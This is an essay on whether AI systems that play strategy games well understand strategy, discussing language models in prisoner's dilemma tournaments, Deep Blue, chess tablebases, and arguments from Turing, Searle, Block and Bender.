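# Does winning at strategy show that a machine understands it?

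## What is being asked when a machine plays well

Some AI systems play games of strategy as well as strong human players or better, and some can also explain their moves in words. A game is strategic here if each player's result depends on the other players' choices as well as their own. Poker is strategic in this sense, and so is a price war once someone has specified the options and the stakes. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether playing such games well shows that a system understands strategy. Language models have sharpened the dispute. They learn to predict text, and their developers usually train them further with feedback or reward. Because their training text includes much of what people have written about strategy, they could perhaps produce good moves, and good reasons for them, by recombining it.

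In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In one match, which had a 25 per cent chance of ending after each round, one of Google's Gemini models defected on the fourth move. Prompted to give its reasoning before choosing, the model wrote that the opponent had defected twice and cooperated once, that the chance of the game ending was a reason to seek short-term points, and that defecting was the best way to get them, "especially since the opponent seems likely to defect as well".

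The model's paragraph and the move at the end of it fit two readings equally well. On the first, the model took in the record of the match and the odds of its continuing, formed a guess about the opponent, and chose accordingly. On the second, it merely continued the text in a likely way. People have written about the prisoner's dilemma for decades, and the training text must contain many sentences that link a short horizon or a hostile opponent with defection, so a system that only continues text might well produce the same paragraph and move. This second reading is the parrot objection, the claim that a language model recombines forms of words from its training text without reference to meaning.

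### The game behind the example

Each round of the tournaments paid the players as follows.

| What happens in the round | Points for player 1 | Points for player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Only player 1 defects | 5 | 0 |
| Only player 2 defects | 0 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |

A player's best response is the move with the highest expected payoff, given a belief about what the other player will do. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating is then worth 3*p* points, and defecting is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + 4*p*. Defecting comes out ahead by 1 + *p*, whatever *p* is. In a single round, then, a player needs no view of the opponent at all, and two players who both follow this logic get 1 point each where they could have had 3. (The advantage of defecting is smallest when the opponent is certain to defect, so the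 model's "especially" is a strange remark if it concerns one round only.)

Repetition changes how players weigh a move, because the other player can respond to it in the next round. Game theorists call the influence of likely later rounds on the present move the shadow of the future. When this influence matters, opponent modelling matters too, which means forming and using a view of what another player believes, wants or will do. Simultaneous choice adds to the need for it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) points out that each side in a simulated nuclear crisis with the same structure has to predict the other's current move, whereas a chess player sees the last move before answering it.

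Gemini's opponent in the match was a short program called Generous Tit for Tat. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move, except that it still cooperates after about one defection in ten. It never defects unprovoked, so if it had defected twice in three moves, as the model wrote, the model must have defected in the first two rounds. The model's rationale (the text in which a model states its reasons for a move) doesn't mention this.

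The defection was a mistake, because cooperation was the best response to Generous Tit for Tat. With a 25 per cent chance of ending after each round, a match has four rounds left on average, counting the current one. A player who keeps defecting against this opponent usually gets 1 point a round and occasionally 5, which averages 1.4 a round, or 5.6 over the rest of the match. A player who switches to cooperation averages only 0.3 points in the current round, but then gets 3 points in each later round. There are three later rounds on average, so the expected total is 9.3.

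But the model did not know whom it was playing. The same record fits Grim Trigger, another program in the tournament, which cooperates until the other player first defects and then always defects. Against Grim Trigger, the model's choice to defect would be right, since defecting earns 1 point a round and cooperating earns none. If the chance of ending had been 75 per cent, defecting would have been right against Generous Tit for Tat too, because a player who kept defecting would expect about 1.9 points and one who switched to cooperation 1.3. The correct move therefore depends on a guess about the opponent and on one number in the prompt, which makes this very simple game useful for looking for reasoning.

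The definition of opponent modelling leaves unclear what counts. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models label a sample of the rationales, and the two applied different standards. One accepted only an explicit hypothesis about the type of player, such as a guess that the opponent was playing Tit for Tat. The other accepted any reasoning that depended on the opponent's past moves. Gemini's rationale meets the looser standard but probably not the stricter one. A program called Bayesian, which played in the same tournaments, does the strict kind of modelling without writing a rationale. It keeps a probability for each of four known strategies, revises the probabilities by Bayes' theorem after every move, and plays the best response to the most likely strategy.

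### Competence, reasoning and understanding

*LLM as a Mastermind* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines strategic reasoning as the ability to foresee and influence what other agents do, whether they are rivals or partners. It lists four features of such reasoning, which are that it aims at a goal, involves interaction, predicts what others will do, and adapts. An observer can look for all four in a record of play. But the definition also says that strategic reasoning involves "understanding the motives, intentions, and potential actions of others", which assumes that a machine that reasons strategically also understands, the very point in dispute. It is therefore safer to use separate words for skilled play and for understanding.

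Strategic competence is choosing moves that serve a goal when the result also depends on what others choose. Whether a system has it depends only on its behaviour. Strategic understanding is whatever people claim or deny that a system has, beyond competence, when they discuss whether it grasps why a move is good. This definition is deliberately open because people disagree about what that extra thing is, and some think there is nothing beyond competence.

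Functional reasoning lies between the two. It is a process that does the job of reasoning by taking in the relevant facts and changing the decision when they change. Testing the Gemini move for it would mean altering the facts to see whether the model still defected when the record showed that its own defections came first, or that the opponent had cooperated throughout. Mentioning a 25 per cent chance of ending does not show that the figure affected the move. The Bayesian program reasons functionally about its opponent's moves, but hardly anyone would say that it understands betrayal.

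People who are unimpressed when a machine plays well usually ask for genuine reasoning, which is reasoning that also meets some further condition. They often don't say what that condition is.

### What "genuine" may demand

*Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, offers a way to sort views of what understanding requires. On what it calls ability-based accounts, understanding consists entirely in the right pattern of performance, and calling it "genuine" adds only that the competence is wider and more reliable. Other accounts and requirements in the framework concern what is inside the system, how the system came to be connected with its subject, and what, if anything, the system experiences.

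Someone who looks inside the machine is asking whether it has the right internal process. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes that a system understands a property of its target when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, is linked to the target by stable principles, and supports reliable prediction. For the prisoner's dilemma, this would require at least that something inside the system represent how the opponent's next move depends on the system's own last move. Behaviour is only indirect evidence of this. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, point out that when a test asks a model what someone else believes, the same correct answer can come from tracking the belief, memorising the test, or using a surface cue in the wording. Changing the test narrows the possibilities,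 because these processes give different answers when the situation changes, but researchers have to examine the system's internals to see the process itself.

On another view, understanding a word requires contact with what it refers to, so "defect" has to be connected with defecting and not only with other words. A winning record has little bearing on whether a system meets this requirement, which depends on its history and its links to the world, because two systems with different histories could make the same moves. Games complicate this, because in a tournament "defect" names something the model actually does, and the result comes back in the next prompt. Chen and colleagues note that when a system is meant to understand a virtual world, the contact it needs is with that world. A model could therefore have the right connection to the game and still lack one to prisons, partners or wars.

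The remaining sense of understanding is conscious grasp, which requires that there be something it is like for the system to see the point of a move. Behaviour is least useful as evidence here. Chen and colleagues observe that there is no widely accepted account of subjective experience or of how to measure it, and a model that writes that it sees the point has only produced more text. A critic who thinks understanding requires consciousness therefore has no reason to change their mind when the machine plays better. Everyone else can debate whether the machine understands strategy without settling whether it is conscious.

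Even once "genuine" is defined, the question still has to specify a system and a target. Chen and colleagues write its general form as "Does S understand T?" and ask anyone who makes a claim to specify both S and T. The system, S, might be a language model alone, or a language model inside a program that makes it write a forecast before each move. The target, T, might be one match, the prisoner's dilemma in general, or strategy at large. Good evidence that a system understands one match can be very weak evidence that it understands strategy at large.

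### Text prediction and self-play

The parrot objection is a claim about where a system's moves come from, so its force depends on how developers made the system. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the usual stages for a language model. Developers gather an enormous amount of text and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words (one common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness"). The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nothing in this stage rewards winning a game, and the model is trained to predict bad strategic advice in the same way as good advice.

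In later stages, developers train the model on examples of following instructions. Human raters then judge its outputs, and further training makes the kind they prefer more frequent. Payne describes the raters as rewarding what they find helpful, harmless and honest. Developers also train what they call reasoning models to produce intermediate text before the answer, often with a reward when the answer is correct.

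Developers give a self-play game program the rules and a way of scoring the result, and the program repeatedly plays copies of itself. Adjustments after the games make the choices that led to wins more likely and other choices less likely. In the pure form of the method, the program learns without human games or commentary. Zhang and colleagues describe older work on machine strategy as tied to board games, video games and similar settings, and as relying heavily on simulation and reinforcement learning (learning from reward). They list poor transfer to new settings as one of its limits.

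The parrot objection does not apply to a program trained purely by self-play, because the program has no human words to recombine. A sceptic can still doubt that it understands anything, but on other grounds, such as a doubt about its inner process: it may have only well-tuned reactions to positions. The objection applies directly to the first stage of a language model's training and less clearly to the rest. Rewarding correct answers favours what works over what is merely likely as text, while rewards from raters favour what people like to read. When a model cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, the move alone does not show whether the model worked out that cooperation brings a better result or absorbed a conciliatory manner that raters preferred.

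### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, the behavior seen on one occasion under particular constraints. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she does not understand the wording of the question. A language model can fail for similar reasons, such as the format of the prompt or a required form of answer that it handles badly. Comparisons with people are also often uneven, with human participants getting instructions and practice trials that the model does not get.

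Strategic competence is an ability in this sense, even though behaviour alone decides whether a system has it. It covers what the system would do across many matches, opponents and horizons, and any one move is only a sample of that. An observer who infers understanding from play therefore first infers a general competence from some moves, and then infers from that competence whatever more "understanding" means. Either step can fail while the other holds.

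Van Duijn and colleagues warn against reading human tendencies into a model's output too readily. They also warn against dismissing an ability because the machine does not exercise it in a recognisably human way, or holding the machine to a standard that people would not meet either. The fourth-move defection could lead to either mistake. The model's fluent rationale makes it look like a calculating player, while the arithmetic makes it look like a system that has missed the point of the game, although many human players have also defected first and then blamed the opponent for retaliating.

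## Can behaviour alone ever be enough?

Anyone watching a prisoner's dilemma tournament sees only the moves and any accompanying text. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines on roughly this kind of evidence. In his game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Turing meant the game to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Rapaport (2026) sides with him in *Has AI Succeeded?* and holds that what intelligence really is matters less than whether people take a machine to be intelligent.

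Turing did have something to say about understanding, though. He noted that examiners already use a version of the game with one respondent, the oral examination, to find out whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". An examiner can ask follow-up questions, and a candidate who has only memorised sentences will sooner or later get one that they don't answer. A pass therefore means more when the examiner has pushed hard. Rapaport borrows a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett between friendly conversation and aggressive probing, and most people who talk to a language model are only having a friendly conversation. (In a Turing test run by researchers at the University of California San Diego, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, according to Erika Johnson, who writes for the university. They took the actual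 humans for human much less often.)

Dennett held that if treating a system as having beliefs and goals reliably predicts what it does, then it really has them, and there is no deeper fact about whether it does. His standard example was a chess computer. One could in principle predict its next move from its circuits or its program, but both methods are far too slow for a person at the board. It is much quicker to treat the computer as wanting to win, knowing the position and being likely to choose a good move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. His view is a form of interpretationism, which holds that a system has whatever beliefs the best interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it.

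The intentional stance works well even on very simple things. Anyone who treats Grim Trigger as a player who never forgives will predict every move it makes, yet the whole program fits on one line. An interpretationist can accept that Grim Trigger has a goal in a very thin sense, and add that richer behaviour needs a richer interpretation. Most other people will conclude that prediction succeeds too easily to settle whether a system understands why a move is good.

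One claim is that behaviour constitutes understanding, so that a system which plays well enough in enough situations thereby understands. Another is that behaviour is evidence of understanding, as a cough is evidence of an infection. Interpretationists hold a version of the first claim, while people who are impressed by a winning machine usually need only the second. A single possible case of perfect play without understanding would refute the first claim, even if nobody could ever build the player. Merely possible cases do not refute the second claim, which becomes doubtful only if good play without understanding is reasonably likely among the systems that people actually meet.

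### What went on inside Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. The philosopher John Searle discussed the match two years later in *I Married a Computer*, an essay in The New York Review of Books. Searle was reviewing a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and took Kurzweil to be offering Deep Blue as evidence of superior intelligence in a machine. (Kurzweil denied this in a letter to The New York Review of Books, and said that the book used Deep Blue to examine how humans and machines approach chess.)

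As Searle describes it, Deep Blue held symbols for the pieces and possible moves. It searched moves and replies twelve levels deep, and sometimes much further, at 200 million positions a second. It scored each final position using a function with about 8,000 factors. It then worked back from those scores to rate the moves available now, and chose the one with the highest score.

The method was nearly fifty years old. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) gave an example of a scoring function in which a queen is worth 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Each extra legal move adds 0.1, and certain kinds of weak pawn subtract 0.5 each. A side with a rook against a bishop and four more legal moves than its opponent is ahead by 5 − 3 + 0.4, or 2.4. For each possible move, the program finds the opponent's reply that would leave the program with the lowest score,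 and it plays the move for which that score is highest. If the lowest scores for its three possible moves are +1, −7 and −6, it plays the first.

Searle objects that the computer's symbols had no chess meaning for the computer, since they could equally have stood for dance steps or baseball plays. He adapts his Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. In the chess version, a man who doesn't know chess receives symbols that, unknown to him, describe a position. He looks up what to do in a book and passes other symbols back. With a good enough book he wins, and people outside wrongly conclude that he understands chess. Searle argues that if the man does not understand chess by running the program, no computer understands it on that basis alone either.

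This is an argument against constitution, since the room supplies the play without the understanding. It depends on inferring from the man's ignorance that there is no understanding anywhere in the room, a step many people reject. Suppose the book contains Deep Blue's program and the man evaluates one position a second. He would need more than six years to do what Deep Blue did in one second. He is working as a slow component, and nobody expects a component to understand what the whole does. Searle could have the man memorise the book, so that the whole system is inside him. People's intuitions differ on whether the man would then understand chess without knowing it, or would still not understand it.

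After the match, commentators said that Deep Blue had no intelligence because it searched "blindly". McDermott (1997) objected within days, in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, that any real explanation of intelligence has to build it from smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent. On this view, the individual steps of an intelligent computer would look just as blind, and the same is true of a brain, whose individual neurons show no intelligence.

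McDermott also doubted that grandmasters know how they find their moves. They may well owe much of their skill to unconsciously comparing the position on the board with 10,000 they have studied, so that the right idea "just occurs to them". A computer that made the same comparison would look laborious only because people could watch it happen. McDermott did not think that grandmasters search as Deep Blue did, but he thought that saying Deep Blue doesn't think about chess was like saying an airplane doesn't fly because it doesn't flap its wings.

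Searle compared thinking to digestion. A perfect computer simulation of a stomach will not digest a pizza, and he thought that a simulation of thinking is no closer to thought. Strategic competence is clearly like flying, because a computer's checkmate is a real checkmate whatever produced it. Strategic understanding might be like either, and we can't tell which from the example of Deep Blue. Searle put it with digestion because he believed that understanding requires consciousness and symbols that mean something to the system.

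Despite this defence, McDermott called Deep Blue unintelligent, or at most "a little bit" intelligent, because it was so narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. Language models can talk about the games they play, so McDermott's objection does not carry over to them, although Searle's does. Bender (2026), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, makes a related objection with an imagined octopus that learns only patterns in form because it has access only to the form of a language.

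### Block's lookup machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) makes the most careful argument against the view that the right behaviour constitutes understanding. Block begins by improving the view he means to refute. If intelligence is defined as passing Turing's test, the test can never be wrong, which is absurd because judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code, mostly by spotting key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, ELIZA ranked "father" above "everybody" and asked what else came to mind about the father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

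Block therefore drops the judge and grants for the sake of argument that someone can define which replies are sensible. He also considers what a system has the capacity to do rather than what it tends to do, to allow for intelligent beings who are paralysed or choose to act stupid. On the improved definition, intelligence in conversation is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By analogy, understanding a game would be the capacity to find a good move after any sequence of moves.

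Block's counterexample is a machine that looks up its replies. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a large enough team with enough funding could in principle list every one in which the second speaker's replies are all sensible. The machine stores this list. When the judge types a first sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and it continues this way until the hour ends. Its replies are always sensible, so it is intelligent by the improved definition. But Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers who wrote them.

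Block argues that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation and yet only one of them be intelligent, because they produce the behaviour differently. He calls this view psychologism. It allows for intelligent beings that work differently from humans. Block imagines Martians who trade with people and write for their journals, but whose minds run on quite different principles, and he says that denying them intelligence would be crude chauvinism. He claims only that some ways of producing behaviour, such as looking up every response, rule out intelligence.

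Anyone can build a lookup table that plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For a player that never randomises, the table needs one stored move for each sequence of moves the opponent might have made so far. There is one such sequence before the first round (the empty one), two before the second, four before the third and eight before the fourth, so four rounds take fifteen entries. Twenty rounds take 1,048,575, and if a match has a 25 per cent chance of ending after each round, only about one match in 300 goes beyond the twentieth. The table could store the moves a Nobel laureate in game theory would make, and nobody could tell the two apart by their moves, but few people would say that the table understands the game.

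Block uses a chess example to answer the objection that he has quietly changed the meaning of "intelligent" by adding a condition about what happens inside. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and seems to be a genius. In fact he copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Everyone stops thinking him a genius on learning this, which suggests that the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances. Block's argument doesn't depend on copying, though. He adds in a note that a lookup machine created by cosmic accident, with no programmers to copy, would be just as unintelligent, because what it does with its input is so elementary.

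*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but finds the evidence in its linguistic behaviour, without reference to its inner processes. A lookup table's limits can indeed show in its behaviour. A table for twenty rounds has no entry for round twenty-one, while Tit for Tat, which just copies the opponent's last move, can continue indefinitely. The table also plays the same way if the payoffs change. But Block can always propose a bigger table. A table for twenty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma that allows for 100 different chances of the match ending and ten possible values of each of the four payoffs needs about a trillion entries, which would fit on a laptop at one bit each.

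### Perfect play from a table

Chess players have used real lookup machines for years. An endgame tablebase lists every legal position with a given small number of pieces, along with its outcome if both sides play perfectly. Its makers start from checkmates and other known wins and work backwards to the positions that lead to them. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* (revoof, 2018) announced the first free seven-piece tablebase on the chess site Lichess. The tablebase covered 423,836,835,667,331 positions, took exactly five months to generate on two machines, and filled 18.4 terabytes.

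A program that consults this tablebase never turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. In one of its positions White can force a win, but needs 517 moves to reach the capture that secures it. Tablebases have also revealed mistakes by very strong players. *Op1* (Lichess, 2026) describes a partial eight-piece tablebase and applies it to a 1976 game between Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi, which was drawn from a position that White could have won.

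This is perfect strategic competence within its range, yet it is about as close to Block's machine as engineering has come. It isn't a pure case, because the seven-piece tables store outcomes and distances rather than moves, so a program that uses them still has to generate the legal moves and compare where they lead. The tables are also heavily compressed. Recording whether a position is won, drawn or lost takes about 1.6 bits without compression, but the seven-piece tables average around 0.35 bits per position even though they also hold distances. Compression works only because positions resemble one another in regular ways. A table compressed further and further would have to rely on more of those regularities, and at some point it would be odd to call it a mere table.

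The tablebase also differs from Block's machine because no person thought of its 517-move win, whereas Block's programmers thought of every clever reply. A grandmaster who plays through the win may see no reason for most of the moves. If the tablebase echoes anything, it echoes an earlier calculation as mechanical as the lookup. Block's remark about the cosmic accident applies here too, since he judges the machine by what it does when it responds.

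Someone who takes the intentional stance towards the tablebase will predict its results perfectly but its moves less well. An ordinary player who is winning wants to give checkmate soon. The seven-piece tables instead lead a program towards the quickest winning capture or pawn move, because either one restarts the count for the rule that makes a game a draw after fifty moves without them. To predict the moves, an observer has to know how the tables were designed. An interpretationist could treat this as a reason to ascribe less to the program than to a human player. That reason would be behavioural, though it depends on noticing a specialised quirk.

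### How far a table can reach

In 1950, Shannon considered a complete "dictionary" of chess positions, with the correct move beside each one, and rejected it as unfeasible.

| What the table has to cover | Entries needed | State of the table |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, 4 rounds | 15 | Anyone could write it out |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 20 rounds | 1,048,575 | Easy to store |
| Chess positions with seven pieces | about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | Complete |
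| Chess positions with eight pieces | about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | About 1.3 per cent done |
| All chess positions (Shannon's estimate) | about 10⁴³ | Out of reach |
| An hour of conversation (Block's estimate) | about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ | Out of reach |

A dictionary for the whole of chess would be more than 10²⁸ times the size of the seven-piece tablebase. So when a program plays well from crowded middlegame positions that nobody has stored, it can't be looking everything up and must be working something out about the position. Its behaviour is therefore evidence of what goes on inside it. This doesn't refute Block, who replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking the claim that behaviour constitutes understanding, and a definition that fails in a possible case is a bad definition.

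At a conference in 1978, Dennett told Block that he accepted the definition with the added condition that the system must avoid an explosion of stored or searched possibilities. Block's first reply, which seems decisive, is that this condition concerns how the system works inside, so anyone who accepts it has already given up the idea that behaviour alone constitutes intelligence. His second reply is a dilemma. If the system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some trimmed-down lookup machine may qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, humans may not qualify, because human thinking may also work only on problems of manageable size.

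Block points out that most people misread things, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to match them might manage with a fairly small store of conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's. Games have the same weakness, because some situations come up far more often than others. The partial eight-piece tablebase holds 1.3 per cent of the legal positions, yet Lichess found that it covers about half of the eight-piece endings that people reach. A player that had stored the common situations and bluffed through the rest could do well for a long time against opponents who kept to them. The size of a game therefore counts as evidence only to the extent that matches reach unusual situations, as Turing's probing examiner would make sure they did.

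Once lookup is ruled out, computation remains, but computation is much less than understanding, as the game of Nim shows. Players take turns to remove matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. Shannon gives the rule for perfect play. The player writes the size of each pile in binary, one under another, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 become 01, 10 and 11, which have two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. Engineers had already built a machine that used this rule to play Nim perfectly.

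For three piles of up to seven matches, a table of 512 entries would play exactly as well as the rule. The table has no entries for larger piles, while the rule still works, so an observer can tell the two apart by their play. But a child who has learned the rule as a trick will win at any size and may have no idea why counting ones leads to good moves. To test whether the child understands this, an examiner would have to change the game (say, by making the player who takes the last match lose) or ask for an explanation.

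Behaviour can also be good evidence of understanding while misleading people about where that understanding is. Von Kempelen built a chess automaton that played against the public, and Maelzel later exhibited it. Most people who wrote about it concluded, correctly, that a chess master was hiding inside. Edgar Allan Poe reached this conclusion by a bad argument. He assumed that a true machine would always win, so an automaton that sometimes lost had to contain a person.

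### From performance to general intelligence

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen, all of UC San Diego. They argued that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their argument that we infer other people's understanding from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. No single test is conclusive, they say, but "evidence accumulates". They think machines should be judged the same way.

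Johnson describes how they grade the evidence in three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation at the level of a Turing test. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which they don't require because hardly any human achieves it. They judged that the best language models had reached the first two tiers. A pocket calculator does not qualify, however well it calculates, because it does only one thing. McDermott had rated Deep Blue lower for the same reason.

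Their method treats behaviour as evidence of intelligence, but they define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, which reads like a claim that behaviour constitutes intelligence. In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a big enough lookup table could handle any task that consists of typed questions and answers, and no one would call it intelligent. This is Block's argument again, and it succeeds against the definition. It doesn't weaken the accumulated evidence, because nobody thinks that a language model contains a table of that size.

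The definition of a world model in the *Nature* comment has a similar flaw. Critics say that language models lack an inner representation of the world, and the comment replies that having one requires only the ability to answer questions about what would happen if circumstances differed. A seven-piece tablebase answers every such question about its own positions. If the rook were one square to the left, for example, it would give the correct result for that position. By this standard the tablebase has a perfect model of seven-piece chess, so either the standard is too low or a list can be a model.

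*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the whole claim to functionalism. Block describes functionalism as the view that a mental state is the state it is because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. A functionalist in this sense has good grounds for denying that a lookup table thinks, since its inner states don't interact as beliefs and goals do. This would give the San Diego researchers an answer to Maudlin, but it would also require them to consider what happens inside a language model, which they say is unnecessary when judging people.

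Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also wrote a reply for *Nature*. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), they stress that different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, which hardly shows that pigeons reason about people in general. They also describe a comparison in which language models and human evaluators rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the humans tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. This is a good warning against judging by final answers alone, but a weaker argument against behavioural evidence, since the researchers detected the difference by looking at more behaviour.

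Vannacci (2026) raised a more radical objection in *AI and the human mind*, published in *Nature* a few weeks after the comment. Vannacci argues that people and language models should not be compared by their outputs as if both were black boxes. Nobody can fully explain how human minds produce behaviour, but on Vannacci's view, statistical optimisation of next-token prediction explains what language models do without reference to understanding. To establish that a model is intelligent, one would need behaviour that this mechanism could not fully explain.

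No physical system could meet this demand if it is taken literally. Neurons presumably account for everything Kasparov did at the board, and if neuroscientists one day explain how, that will not show that he understood nothing. McDermott's point about blind steps applies here too. Vannacci's explanation is also less complete than it looks. Keller and Eisenmann invoke the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that a full account of an information-processing system has to cover the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the hardware. Developers know a language model's hardware and the objective they trained it on, but they mostly don't know the procedure, and they cannot predict from the other two which abilities a model will have. "It predicts the next token" is true of Gemini whether it weighed the odds of the match continuing or copied a familiar sentence about short horizons.

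Maudlin has a more modest version of the objection, and it is harder to answer. When we infer intelligence from behaviour, we are inferring the best explanation of that behaviour, and we have to use everything we know. A shopper can normally tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a tree, but a glance is much weaker evidence in a town where many people make convincing imitation fruit. Engineers built language models to produce text like that of people who understand what they are writing about, so the text is weaker evidence of understanding than it would be from a person, though it may still be evidence. A model that has read decades of commentary on the prisoner's dilemma could be relying on the commentators as Jones relied on the two grandmasters when his trick would have failed as soon as one of them left the room.

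## The parrot objection and what it predicts

Jones could not have made a single move without the grandmasters. On the parrot objection, a language model depends in much the same way on the people who wrote its training text. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the idea its most careful form in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), a response to claims that language models understood language. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

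Bender and Koller defined an expression, *e*, as a piece of linguistic form, such as a string of letters. A communicative intent, *i*, is what someone uses the expression to get across, and it is usually about something outside language. They defined meaning as the set of pairs (*e*, *i*) that the language makes available, and understanding as getting from *e* to *i*. Bender writes in her lecture slides that form is a language model's only input. The training text contains only the expressions, and Bender and Koller argued that no learner could recover the intents from it.

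Their thought experiment about an octopus illustrates this. Two people live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. When the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus can probably get away with praising the idea. Then the islander meets an angry bear and asks how to fend it off with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't send anything useful.

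The octopus is assumed to be clever, so it fails because it lacks contact with the things the islanders talk about, not because it reasons poorly. Suppose the islanders had also played chess over the cable in ordinary notation. The octopus could have learned the legal moves from the record, and perhaps the good ones, because a game of chess consists of little more than its moves and its result. It could then beat an islander at chess and still be unable to help with the bear. Someone can therefore accept the whole argument and still expect a system that learns only from form to become strategically competent, at least in games that can be played entirely through text.

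But Bender and Koller did expect the lack of contact to show in behaviour. In an appendix, they gave the language model GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" to complete. It failed, and they wrongly argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. Within the year, GPT-3, which OpenAI had also trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers. The bear is also a doubtful test, because the octopus's failure could come from too little text as easily as from a lack of contact with bears. The octopus had only overheard two islanders chatting, whereas a current language model would give sensible advice about bears because many people have written about them.

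### The passage from 2021

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Most of that paper concerns the costs of very large models, the prejudices in their training data, and the harm that synthetic text can do. "Stochastic" means random but with a definite distribution. *In defense of stochastic parrots* gives the example of poker, where nobody knows what the next deal will bring, but the frequencies settle down over many deals. Bender and colleagues described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of words from its training data, based on how probable the combinations are and "without any reference to meaning".

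According to the same passage, the text a model generates is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind. A strategic player needs something like the last two. Bluffing, for example, requires some view of what the other player believes. So if a language model's moves are no better grounded than its sentences, its opponent modelling is an illusion.

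Salvaggio (2026), in a sympathetic sentence-by-sentence reading, points out that the parrot paper's denial is about what the text is based on and leaves open what else a system may contain. Salvaggio still finds the claim about the reader the hardest to accept, because a whole industry adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader. The paper's reason for the denial is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio raises the objection that a great deal of the internet is people doing exactly that, and answers that the data preserve the form of such exchanges but not the intent behind them.

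This answer is fair about intent but weaker about whether a system models its reader. A system that has to predict the next line of an argument between two people will predict better if it keeps track of what each of them believes, and training favours whatever predicts better. Whether training has produced this tracking has to be tested, because the fact that the training data are text doesn't settle it.

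### What the authors say now

Two of the paper's authors returned to the phrase in 2026. Margaret Mitchell, who appears on the paper as Shmargaret Shmitchell, published an essay in March titled *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*. She applies the phrase to language models, not to the larger "AI systems" that companies build around them. She says a language model produces short, probable continuations of the preceding text and isn't designed to repeat its training text verbatim. She also defends the phrase as a warning, because people tend to assume that human-like output comes from a human-like process.

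In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) concedes less. She writes that the models behind chatbots are more complex than ELIZA but are still, at bottom, "only manipulating linguistic form". She thinks it probable that the system models how word forms are distributed and that the people testing it mistake the result for reasoning. She argues that claims about a model's capabilities extrapolate from a finite set of test questions and are unsupported without a theory of how the system gets its answers. She is right to distrust the extrapolation, but requiring a theory is very strict, since people judge one another without one.

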